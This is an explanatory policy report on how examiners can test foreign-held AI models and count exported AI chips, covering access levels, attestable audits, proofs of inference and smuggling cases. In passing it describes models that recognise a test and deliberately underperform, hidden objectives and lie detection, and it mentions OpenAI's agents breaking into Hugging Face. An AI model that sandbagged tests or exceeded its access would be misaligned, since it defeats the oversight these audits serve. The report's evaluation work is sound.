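An examiner can learn from contracts and training logs how a group built its model, but has to test the model to find out what it will do. The invented group's master copy of the weights is in California, and the examiner may be in Brussels. The parent could let the examiner query the model over a network, invite the examiner to its offices, hand over a copy, or load the model into a sealed computing environment that neither side can look inside. Whichever it chooses, the two sides must also agree on how much of the model's inner workings the examiner may see.

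### Choosing a level of access

The right level of access depends on the claim. Suppose the parent says that its model won't help anyone break into a company's network.

With ordinary API access, the examiner sends requests as a customer would. If the model writes a working attack, the claim is false. If it never does, the examiner can't tell whether the model lacks the skill or has learned to refuse, or whether a separate filter blocked its answers. The difference matters because a thief who copied the weights would not copy the filter. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adds that evaluators who can test only the product on sale will find any danger only after its release.

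The developer can instead offer API access with the safeguards off, by disabling the filters and providing a "helpful-only" version of the model, which doesn't refuse. If this version also fails to write the attack, the examiner has some evidence that the model lacks the skill, although it might have succeeded with a better prompt or better tools. Running the same requests on both versions shows how much protection the safeguards add.

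Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Charnock and colleagues say that reading it can help an examiner tell a refusal or apparent underperformance from a real limit on the model's ability. For example, the model might write that it recognises a test and should do badly. This reasoning may leave out things that influenced the answer, so an examiner should also ask for logs of what the model did, such as which servers an agent contacted.

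Some developers also reveal the probability that the model gave each possible next word. If the model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a harmful answer, the examiner can read that number directly instead of sending tens of thousands of requests to estimate it. But the same probabilities can reveal details of the model's size and design, so developers are reluctant to share them.

Fine-tuning access lets the examiner train the model further. If a short training run on examples of network attacks makes the model good at them, a customer or thief could probably do the same. The developer can offer this access through an interface without releasing the weights. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) uses the term "de facto white-box access" for access that lets examiners run any process on a model but not copy it.

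An examiner who has the weights can also study the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it works. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites an exercise in which auditors looked for a model's hidden objective. A team with the weights and the training data found it, but a team with only API access did not. Because the first team also had the training data, the exercise doesn't show how much the weights alone helped. In a cross-border audit, sharing the weights may require an export licence.

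The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access but does not define the term. Charnock and colleagues suggest three levels of access. API access with minimal information might be enough for a minor update. A model with significantly better capabilities would need partial access to its internals and substantial information about it. Full access would suit a step change in capabilities, or cases when the decision to release depends on the test.

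### How much access, data and compute an audit needs

Goyal and colleagues tested whether an auditor who is refused access to a model's internals can compensate with more queries or more computation. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to carry out three kinds of audit. For each kind, they varied the number of the model's layers the probe could see, the number of queries it could use and the probe's size.

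The first audit estimated a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers and gave the probes between 4 and 100 queries per estimate. For all but the smallest probes, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Access to the model's internals reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, probably because a fairness gap is a property of the model's outputs.

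In the second audit, a simulated developer sometimes cheated by returning the model's answer to a different question. The researchers scored each probe by how often it rated a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Probes given only the final predictions scored about 0.5, however many queries they had. Averaged over all the amounts of data and probe sizes, the probes' score rose by 0.08 when they were also given the model's raw score, by another 0.06 with the last hidden layer, and by 0.05 with the first. The failure of the predictions-only probes is the most worrying result for an examiner who tests a foreign model over a network, because the answers alone may contain no sign that the developer has swapped them.

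The third audit looked for lies by four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. On average, a probe trained on 3,000 transcripts without access to any of the model's hidden layers scored 0.90. With access to one hidden layer, the probe scored 0.92 when trained on 100 transcripts and 0.98 when trained on 3,000. A developer that won't reveal its model's internals could therefore partly compensate by providing many more transcripts.

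These scores fell sharply on kinds of lie that the probes were not trained on. Probes with the most data and full access averaged 0.99 on the kinds they were trained on and 0.67 on new kinds, and extra data sometimes made the probes worse. An examiner who reports a detector's score should therefore say which kinds of lie it was trained on.

The results are a weak guide to tests for dangerous capabilities. The classifiers in the first two audits had only five inputs each, and "access" meant reading a model's internals, not fine-tuning it. The benefit of access also varied between language models. Probes given only the text of the replies scored 0.78 on Mistral's model and 0.91 on Google's Gemma, so a rule based on one model could be wrong for the other.

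### Sample size and rate limits

A test with no failures only puts an upper limit on a model's failure rate. Suppose an examiner runs 3,000 independent trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of this result would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. A higher failure rate would make it even less likely. The examiner can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials.

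The trials have to be independent. If the examiner rewords 30 basic requests 100 times each, the 3,000 trials may provide little more evidence than 30 would, which would put the limit near 10%. The limit also applies only to the kind of request tested, and an attacker will keep looking for a kind that works.

Suppose each trial is an agent carrying out a task that takes 200 calls to the model. The 3,000 trials then need 600,000 calls. If the developer allows 60 calls a minute, the test takes 10,000 minutes, or about seven days without a break. Testing the model with its safeguards on and then off would take about two weeks.

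Examiners often have less time than this. Charnock and colleagues note that Britain's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In five days at 60 calls a minute, an examiner could finish at most 2,160 runs. If none of them failed, the examiner could conclude only that the failure rate was below about 0.14%. A developer can weaken a test just by leaving its normal rate limit in place, without refusing any request. The access agreement should specify the number of calls per minute as well as the number of days.

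### The Mythos negotiations

Agreeing on access to a model can take much longer than testing it, as the European Union found with Anthropic's Mythos. Anthropic previewed the model in April 2026 but limited access to a group of vetted organisations, called Project Glasswing, because Mythos was so good at finding security flaws. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos* reports that the group had more than forty members, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Google.

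Britain's AI Security Institute was among the first organisations outside the United States to test Mythos. No EU institution had access, even though the model had found vulnerabilities in systems that European banks and governments use every day. Euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several member states demanded access, according to The Next Web.

IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that OpenAI offered the Commission access to one of its models while Anthropic was still under pressure over Mythos. A week earlier, Anthropic had declined to meet members of the European Parliament and representatives of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that the EU would make sure it got access to Mythos, if needed, once the AI Office's enforcement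 powers began in August.

In late May, Commission officials went to San Francisco to ask for access. Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported that the meetings were planned for May 28, while Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* dates them to May 29. That weekend, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on June 1.

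The offer did not give ENISA immediate access, because the EU first had to arrange suitable security. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* quotes a source as saying that the priority was to agree terms for "secure access". It was also unclear how much access Anthropic itself would have to EU systems when European bodies used Mythos, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, which cites the Financial Times. The EU had good reason to ask, because a company that runs a model on its own servers may be able to see which weaknesses the model finds in a customer's network.

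The US export directive in June then cut off foreign users. Even after the government eased it, the position of foreign institutions was still unclear, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). On September 10, more than three months after the offer, Regnier confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it.

By then ENISA already had access to two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Astra (Newman, 2026, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*). It had received Astra about a week after the model's launch, according to Punto Informatico's *L'Europa mette alla prova Mythos 5 e GPT-6 Astra*. This suggests that a developer can arrange access quickly if it wants to. However, OpenAI may have offered a different kind of access, and the June directive had not applied to its models.

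ENISA's access did not include Mythos 5.1, the latest version. Britain's AI Security Institute did not get that version either, according to Business Standard, which cited a person familiar with the matter. The institute had tested the original Mythos early, but that did not entitle it to test later versions.

Punto Informatico seems wrong to describe ENISA's access as one of the first uses of Article 55 of the AI Act. That article sets duties for developers, and the Commission's power to demand access is in Article 92. The Commission credited the access to "constructive engagement" with Anthropic, although the powers it gained in August may have helped it in the talks. ENISA does not enforce the Act's rules on models, so its tests are no substitute for an evaluation by the AI Office.

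### Four places to run a test

Both sides have to consider where the weights will be during the test and who will be able to see the examiner's questions.

| Arrangement | Advantage for the examiner | Risk for the developer | What could mislead the examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote testing | Needs no travel and little equipment | Outputs may reveal details of the model | The developer could read the questions or switch models |
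| Secure room at the developer | Can see internals and talk to staff | A visitor could leak secrets | The developer sets up the machines and supplies the records |
| Copy on the examiner's machines | Private questions and unlimited repeats | Someone could steal the weights | The copy may differ from the model in use |
| Sealed computing environment | A signed result that others can check | A hardware flaw could expose the weights | A badly designed test also gets a signature |

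Remote testing is usually the easiest way to examine a model held in another country because the weights stay where they are. The examiner has to trust the developer to run the right model and not to study the questions. Regulation 2026/1755 lets the Commission order a provider to switch off logging of the Commission's tests, but a private auditor would need the provider to agree to this in a contract.

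In a secure room, the examiner works on the developer's equipment under supervision. Charnock and colleagues list precautions used in other industries, such as escorts, visitor screening, accounts that expire automatically and a ban on wireless connections for outside devices. These reduce the risk of a leak, but the developer still controls what is in the room. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the two sides had agreed on seven questions in advance, OpenAI could redact non-public information from the researchers' report, and the researchers could not query the main model involved. They therefore had less freedom to question a model than an ordinary customer has.

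An examiner with a copy of the weights can test for as long as necessary and repeat the test after the developer has replaced the model. But large models need a lot of hardware. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per weight, so the examiner would need at least 13 H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, just to load it. The developer also can't be sure that the examiner has deleted every copy afterwards. This arrangement is most practical for open-weight models, which the examiner can test without the developer's help.

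### How an attestable audit works

A sealed computing environment could let an examiner in Brussels test a Californian developer's model without the developer releasing its weights or the examiner revealing its questions. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a prototype in *Attestable Audits*. It uses a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer with encrypted memory, meant to keep out even the computer's operator. The hardware can also produce a signed statement, called an attestation, about the software it is running.

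1. The examiner prepares a test program and a set of questions, and agrees them with the regulator.
2. The environment starts up from published software and creates an encryption key. The hardware signs a statement that identifies the software and the key. Both sides check the signature and compare the software with the published version.
3. The developer encrypts the weights, and the examiner encrypts the program and questions. Each sends its files to the environment, which can open them without showing them to the other side.
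4. The environment calculates a hash of each file and runs the test. It isolates the model and test program from its own software so that neither can change the measurements.
5. It releases one overall result, such as a score, with a signed statement that links the result to the hashes. Both go into a public log.
6. To serve customers, the developer loads the model into another sealed environment, which refuses any model whose hash doesn't match the log. Each answer comes with a signed statement linking it to the model, the prompt and the test result.

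The prototype was expensive to run. Schnabl and colleagues ran a small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, on Amazon's cloud and sent it 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. Processing 100,000 tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word) cost $5.80 in the sealed environment, about 48 times as much as the $0.12 it cost on an ordinary graphics chip. The paper reports a difference of 21.7 times, but that figure matches the gap between the graphics chip and an ordinary processor without a sealed environment, which cost $2.61. Sealing the environment roughly doubled the cost, and using a processor instead of a graphics chip accounts for the rest of the difference.

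Speed would be a greater obstacle in a long test. The prototype processed 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on the graphics chip. If each of the 600,000 calls in the agent test involved 500 tokens, a low figure for agents, one prototype machine would need about five years and the graphics chip 17 days. Schnabl and colleagues expect that sealed environments on graphics chips could reduce the extra cost to about five times that of ordinary use. At the time, though, these environments could not span several chips, as large models require.

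The researchers compressed the model's weights to fit them into memory. An environment can sign a statement that a compressed model came from a particular original, but the two may not behave alike. The compressed Llama answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly, and the uncompressed version 58.9%. A compressed model might also fail at a cyberattack that the original could carry out, so a clean test result for the compressed model is weak evidence about the original.

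Both sides must trust the company that makes the hardware, in this case Amazon. Researchers have broken the protection of some earlier systems. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the test on hardware from several makers so that everyone can rely on the one they trust. This makes a false result less likely but increases the risk of theft, because a flaw in any one system could expose the weights. The maker's nationality may matter too, since a Chinese developer might not want to put its weights into an environment that an American company designed.

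The signature is also no evidence of the test's quality. If the questions are too easy, or the model recognises the test and deliberately does badly, the environment will still sign the misleading result.

### What zero-knowledge proofs can do

A zero-knowledge proof would let the developer show that a particular model produced an answer without revealing the weights or requiring anyone to trust a hardware maker. The developer first publishes a commitment, a code that fixes the weights as a hash does. It then runs the model and produces a mathematical proof that those weights give that answer. Anyone can check the proof, but producing it takes far more computing than producing the answer.

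Until recently, this made the method impractical. *DiFR* (2025) cites zkLLM, a system that needed 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. Since a model makes one pass for each new token, proving a 2,000-token answer would have taken about 18 days. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) cites a newer system that proves 86 to 174 tokens a minute.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that hides the weights and works on Llama 4 Maverick, the largest model in recent work. Maverick has about 400 billion parameters but uses only about 16 billion of them for any one token. FlashProve processes about 111 tokens a second on a single H100. By default, however, each proof confirms only one token of the answer, the model's most likely next token after a given text. It doesn't check the random choices models normally make between likely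 words, and it can't detect that a provider cut an answer short. Solberg's own system competes with FlashProve, so the paper's comparison is not neutral.

Sable proves whole answers, including those random choices, for models with about 32 billion parameters. On one graphics chip, proving 4,096 tokens took 92.5 seconds, 41 to 50 times as long as computing them, and cost 6.4 cents. But the proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal the weights of a closed model, so they suit open-weight models better. Sable also works on a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. In one test, this version's most likely next token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions. The provider has to serve this version to customers for the proof to apply to what they receive.

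In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) tries to avoid that problem by proving answers from models as companies already run them. Song, an independent researcher, reports that a proof involving a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of computing. Song also says that part of the argument that the method hides private data is unfinished.

A faster approach checks only a sample of the calculation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to a record of the whole calculation in 5.8 milliseconds and then reveals a small part of it. zkLLM took 388 seconds on the same 7-billion-parameter model. Checking a sample gives less certainty than a full proof, and the provider has to reveal the weights used in the sampled part.

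An examiner could already use these methods to spot-check some answers from models of the sizes tested. Such a proof would help the examiner detect a developer answering with a different model. It would not show that the model is safe, and the examiner would still have to confirm that the commitment belongs to the model customers use.

### Checking that the tested model is the one in use

ENISA's results for Mythos 5 may not hold for Mythos 5.1. Song points out that even when the name stays the same, customers can't verify which model a provider ran, what numerical precision it used, what hidden instructions it added or how much reasoning it allowed. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding lapse automatically when any of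 those conditions changes.

The examiner should therefore record a hash of the tested weights, along with the hidden instructions, filters and other settings. In the invented group, the examiner would compare this hash with the one in the inventory, and then with hashes of the files on the servers that answer customers' requests. If the parent serves some customers from the Emirates, the examiner needs hashes from there too. Someone independent should calculate the hashes on randomly chosen servers, because a company engineer could send the expected hash without calculating it.

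A different hash is not proof of cheating, because providers compress models to save money and compression changes the hash. But the parent would have to explain the change, and the examiner might have to repeat part of the test. A matching hash is not enough on its own, because the parent could use the same weights with weaker filters.

The examiner can also send the same prompts to the tested copy and to the public service and compare the answers. The answers will not always match, even if the model is the same. Solberg explains that results can change with the number of requests a chip handles together and the order in which it adds numbers, and that one different word changes everything after it. The examiner therefore has to compare patterns over many prompts. In a more precise method, TOPLOC, the provider records a fingerprint of the model's activations as it answers. A checker can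 then repeat the calculation and see whether the fingerprint is close enough, but this again requires access to the weights, which the developer may have refused.

Some of these prompts should come from accounts that the developer can't link to the examiner. Otherwise, the developer could send the examiner's requests to the tested model and everyone else's to another. The hospital in Lyon could submit some of the prompts itself and save the answers.

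The access agreement can require the parent to report every change to the weights, filters or hidden instructions, and to allow a short repeat test after each one. At 60 calls a minute, 300 agent runs would take about 17 hours. If no run failed, the repeat would only put the failure rate below about 1%, compared with 0.1% for the full test. It would still probably reveal a change that made the model fail in one run out of fifty.

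## Counting and locating chips in foreign data centres

An examiner who has tested a group's model still has to check the group's chips. Suppose the group declares 10,000 chips in the Emirates and 2,000 in Singapore. By visiting both sites, the examiner can confirm that those chips are there, but not that the group has no others elsewhere.

### American end-use checks

The main precedent for these visits is the end-use check by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. It made 54 of them before shipment, to confirm that the foreign buyer was genuine, and the rest afterwards. Its export control officers, who work from American embassies and consulates, made about 88% of the checks.

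BIS had only 11 of these officers abroad in 2025, according to the text of a House bill on Congress.wiki, and dozens of countries had no assigned officer. If those 11 officers made 88% of the checks, each averaged about 147 a year, on all kinds of goods. Other Commerce Department staff make some of the remaining checks. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found in a review of firearms exports that these staff lacked guidance, so BIS could not be sure they were qualified or impartial.

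The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) found that BIS selected 174 shipments to China and Hong Kong for a check in fiscal year 2024, about one in every 10,000. The low rate would matter less if BIS chose the riskiest shipments and followed up on them. But of 642 checks over five years, 99 were still open in the bureau's computer system, including 23 that nobody had carried out. Managers learned of this backlog from the auditors. In 13 cases, staff had failed to put Chinese companies with bad results on a watch list.

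### When someone prevents a check

American officials need the host government's consent for these visits. In China, the Ministry of Commerce arranges the visits and sends its own officials along, which gives the company time to prepare.

An officer who can't finish a check rates it "unverified", which is not a finding of wrongdoing. The company may have refused entry, or the officer may have been unable to find the company or learn what happened to the goods. BIS can then put the company on its Unverified List. Exporters cannot use licence exceptions to supply a listed company. If the goods need no licence, the exporter must first get a signed statement in which the company promises, among other things, to cooperate with end-use checks.

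The Entity List is harsher than the Unverified List, because BIS often refuses to license sales to the companies on it. Since October 2022, BIS has had a timetable for governments that block checks. After 60 days without a visit, it begins to add the company to the Unverified List, and after another 60 days it begins to move the company to the Entity List. A company can therefore lose its American suppliers because its government refused a check, which is hard on an innocent company but gives the government a reason to consent.

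The policy seems to have worked in China. Post-shipment checks there and in Hong Kong rose from 62 in fiscal year 2022 to 238 the next year, although the end of China's Covid restrictions probably helped. In December 2022 BIS took more than 20 Chinese companies off the Unverified List after successful checks. It moved nine Russian companies to the Entity List because Russia was still preventing visits. The threat of listing puts less pressure on a company that already has all the chips it wants.

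### Reporting terms for foreign data centres

Under its Data Center Validated End User programme, BIS vets a foreign data centre and then lets it receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that an approved data centre must keep inventory logs and report to BIS twice a year. It must also accept visits by American officials. These terms are published in the regulations. The general record-keeping rules for exports do not require inventory logs, so a buyer outside the programme may not have them, although they are the records an inspector most needs.

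Much less is public about the Gulf. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised exports of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or their equivalent, to each of two companies, G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. BIS's annual report says that the US agreements with both countries have "strong security conditions" but does not list them. A 2025 law requires BIS to report to congressional committees on end-use checks and on some licence applications, according to Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025). The reports on licence applications cover only those involving companies on two restricted lists, so they would not help someone who wanted to read the Gulf licences.

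An auditor of the Emirati subsidiary therefore can't look up how often the subsidiary must report to BIS, or whether BIS may visit without notice. The auditor should ask the subsidiary for its licence and past reports to BIS, and compare the serial numbers in them with the inventory. American law restricts what the government may publish about a licence, but the company can normally share its own copy.

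According to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, the November 2026 BIS rule on chip exports to Singapore and four other countries exempts chips for companies that have an American headquarters or ultimate parent and meet reporting requirements. The research affiliate in Singapore rents its chips, so the exemption would probably depend on who owns the company it rents from.

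### Counting a sample

An inspector can check for missing chips among the 10,000 in the Emirates by picking a random sample of serial numbers from the subsidiary's list and asking to see those chips. If 200 are missing, the chance that any one chip in the sample is present is 98%, and the chance that 150 in a row are all present is about 0.98^150, or 5%. Checking 150 chips therefore gives a 95% chance of finding at least one missing.

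| Chips missing out of 10,000 | Chips to check for a 95% chance of finding a gap |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 |
| 200 | 148 |
| 20 | About 1,390 |
| 1 | 9,500 |

Before the visit, the inspector has to decide how large a discrepancy in the chip count would matter, because looking for a very small one takes almost as long as counting every chip.

The calculation assumes that the inspector picks chips one by one. H100s usually come in servers of eight, and a smuggler would probably take whole servers, so 200 missing chips could mean 25 missing servers out of 1,250. An inspector who saved time by opening 19 servers and checking all 152 chips inside would have about a 32% chance of discovering that any were missing. A 95% chance would require checking about 140 servers.

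A chip may also be missing for an innocent reason, such as having been replaced during a repair. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, the Emirati subsidiary would replace about 45 chips a year. It should have a repair record for each, with the serial number of the replacement.

Inspectors need to check more than serial numbers, because people can move or forge labels. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three men connected with Super Micro, a Californian server maker, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers to China through companies in South-East Asia. According to the indictment, they showed inspectors dummy servers with copied labels in place of machines that had already gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

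Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors get the names and credentials of the company's representatives in advance, check the labels for tampering and make sure the equipment works. A stronger check is attestation, in which the inspector sends a random number to a powered-on chip, which signs it with a secret key built into the hardware. The inspector should connect directly to the server and unplug its other network cables, so that a chip in another building can't answer.

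Video inspections cost less than inspections in person. An auditor can direct an employee with a camera to unexpected racks and ask for unscripted actions, which makes it harder to substitute prerecorded or AI-generated footage. BIS could also demand that an owner deliver randomly chosen chips to a nearby American embassy within 24 to 48 hours. I doubt this deadline is tight enough, because a courier could fly a chip from southern China to Singapore in an afternoon. Avellar and Grunewald suggest requiring owners to use an established shipping company, whose records would make such a trip easier to detect.

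### The Megaspeed counts

Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company under investigation on suspicion of diverting chips to China, has bought more than 136,000 Nvidia processors since 2023 for $4.6 billion to $4.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026). American officials, Nvidia and reporters have all tried to find out where the processors went.

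In September 2024 a BIS official visited a Megaspeed data centre in Malaysia where Nvidia equipment was still in its original boxes. Officials worried that the company might send the boxes elsewhere after the inspection, but had no proof, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*. Even a perfect count that day could not have shown where the equipment would be a week later. In June 2025 BIS agents and Singaporean officers checked again and interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive, according to the US Department of Justice's *JOINT STATEMENT FROM DEPARTMENT OF COMMERCE AND DEPARTMENT OF JUSTICE* (2026). The statement does not give the number of chips they found.

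Nvidia relied on sales records and its own visits to count and locate Megaspeed's chips. It told American officials how many chips Megaspeed had bought through hardware partners, which build Nvidia's chips into servers. Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, reports Bloomberg's finding that this count was 50,000 too low. In mid-November 2025, Nvidia told Bloomberg that its inventory checks had found everything in place. The next month, it said it had checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware there, but it did not say how many chips they held. Nvidia had also told American officials that it had visited eight data-centre operators, two of which said they had no Megaspeed hardware.

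That December, Nvidia said its review had found no evidence of diversion, according to UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*. This is weaker evidence than an independent count because Nvidia was checking one of its own large customers.

Reporters used customs and shipping records to trace Nvidia chips sent to Megaspeed. Nvidia says it has banned all sales to Megaspeed since June 2025, but Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, in November 2025. The New York Times found that more than $800 million of Nvidia hardware went to Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary between October 2025 and February 2026, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia hardware worth $800 million reached a firm*. The two figures probably include many of the same chips, since both cover November. Nvidia says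 the Commerce Department let it send Megaspeed replacement parts after the ban, but these are unlikely to explain so large a shipment.

The counts differ partly because they measure different things. Nvidia's invoices may record only the sale to the company that builds the server. An import record shows what entered Malaysia but not what later left. A site visit covers one building on one day. To reconcile the counts, an examiner would need to add up all the chips Megaspeed bought, subtract documented sales and losses, and compare the result with a count at every site on the same date. Megaspeed's American law firm is making an inventory, which could supply some of this information if outsiders can check it against the sellers' records.

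Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia Pares Gains As Report Traces Shipment Of Restricted AI Blackwell Chips* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Bloomberg traced a rack of GB300 chips to a data-centre project in Shanghai. A Chinese company had pledged the rack as collateral for a $14 million loan. Bloomberg used a public warranty database to trace the serial number to Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker. The project had links to Megaspeed's founder, but Bloomberg had no evidence that Megaspeed had diverted the hardware. It was also unclear whether the US government had authorised the shipment.

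Malaysia's trade ministry says it never gave Megaspeed's subsidiary the permit that companies have needed since July 2025 to re-export advanced American chips. It is working with customs to find out whether any chips left the country, according to Știrile ProTV's *Malaezia anchetează o filială Megaspeed, client Nvidia, suspectată de deturnarea cipurilor AI*. Reuters reviewed records of 110 internal contract approvals at Megaspeed and found none that showed hardware reaching China, according to Dnews' *Αποκάλυψη Reuters*. In late November the US government added Megaspeed to a trade blacklist. By early December the public evidence showed that large shipments had reached Megaspeed after Nvidia's ban, but not that the company had sent any chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

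### Finding chips that are not on the list

Suppose the Emirati subsidiary has 12,000 chips but lists only 10,000, and keeps the other 2,000 in a warehouse. An inspector could check every serial number on the list and find nothing wrong. The International Atomic Energy Agency had a similar problem in Iraq, where it failed to detect a secret nuclear weapons programme partly because it relied on inspecting particular facilities. It later began to use a much wider range of information about each country.

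To find hidden chips, the examiner can check the inventory for the serial number of every chip sold to the group. Nvidia sells through server makers and distributors as well as directly, and distributors often supply smaller resellers, so the examiner needs sales records from all of these companies. A chip bought second-hand through a shell company could still escape the search. Avellar and Grunewald propose a central register of chips and their owners, which would help if resellers and foreign governments reported transfers to it.

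Power use can reveal extra equipment in a declared building. At full load, the 10,000 declared chips would need about 14 megawatts, and all 12,000 about 16.8. If the utility's meter showed 16 megawatts, the subsidiary would have to explain what else it was running. A reading of 14 would not rule out undeclared chips, because 12,000 chips can draw that much at less than full load. The reading also would not include a warehouse with its own meter. To find one, the examiner would need the utility to identify other customers with a heavy load day and night.

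Satellite images can show new buildings, electrical substations and rows of cooling units. An examiner can compare dated images to tell whether a site has grown since the last inventory. This method works best for very large sites. The 2,000 hidden chips would need less than 3 megawatts and could sit inside an existing data centre without changing its appearance from above.

Examiners can also use records kept for other purposes, such as the loan filing that revealed the rack in Shanghai. Insurance policies, warranty claims and repair orders may contain serial numbers too. Some employees will know about a hidden warehouse, and the US Senate has passed a bill that would give whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines collected in chip-smuggling cases, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

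### Locating a chip by signal delay

A chip can help prove its own location if a server somewhere nearby measures how quickly it answers.

1. A landmark server, whose location the examiner knows, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.
4. Other landmark servers repeat the test, and the chip must be within the area where all their distance limits overlap.

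A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the round trip takes 4 milliseconds, the signal took at most 2 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within 400 kilometres of the server. It may be much closer, because cables take indirect routes and equipment adds delays.

A 400-kilometre circle around Abu Dhabi includes Qatar and part of Iran, so this result would not prove that the chip is in the Emirates. But it would rule out China, which is about 2,500 kilometres away at its closest, because a signal in fibre would need at least 25 milliseconds for the round trip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes that chips near a border with a restricted country need an unusually precise check. A denser network of landmarks would help, though no realistic network could reliably distinguish a chip in Singapore from one just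 across the strait in Malaysia.

An owner can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away, but can't make a signal travel faster than light. The 400-kilometre limit assumes ordinary fibre. A radio link or hollow-core fibre can carry a signal at close to 300 kilometres per millisecond, which would extend the limit to almost 600 kilometres. Avellar and Grunewald also warn that fast private cables can make a chip appear to be in another place. This affects systems that estimate distance from typical internet speeds more than those that only calculate the maximum possible distance. An attacker who controlled a landmark server could falsify its measurements.

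The method can't locate chips that are switched off or in boxes, as Megaspeed's were in 2024. A chip that doesn't respond may be broken, disconnected or in the wrong country, so someone still has to check in person. A correct response doesn't show who is using the chip or what it is computing. Someone who extracted the chip's secret key could also make another device respond in its place.

An owner might also remove the location check by reinstalling an older version of the chip's firmware (its built-in software). *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that H100s appear to have some protection against this, but that the protection is probably not secure enough.

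### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

The technology has advanced quickly. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) stated that it was not possible to know a chip's location or owner after export. Since then, researchers have built a basic version of the delay test for H100s, and Nvidia has been developing software that locates chips by measuring delays to its own servers, starting with its newer Blackwell chips. Nvidia first offered the software as an option. At the end of November 2026, it said it would begin requiring chip buyers outside the United States to use software that identifies the location of AI servers, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*.

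For an audit, it matters who can see and check the results. If Nvidia alone runs the servers and reports only a total, the examiner has to trust a company whose chip count for Megaspeed was 50,000 short. The examiner should ask for the result, time and signed reply for each serial number.

The Chip Security Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, would legally require checks on exported chips. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), the committee's version does not force manufacturers to add location tracking or a remote off switch, and the Commerce Secretary could waive some of its rules. Commerce would have up to a year to require a security mechanism for exported chips, which could be location checks or "periodic on-site audits or inventories", as quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security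 Act* (2026). Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, objects that a company could move chips before an inspection it expected. She is right that inspections must be random or at very short notice, and Commerce could still require this in its rules.

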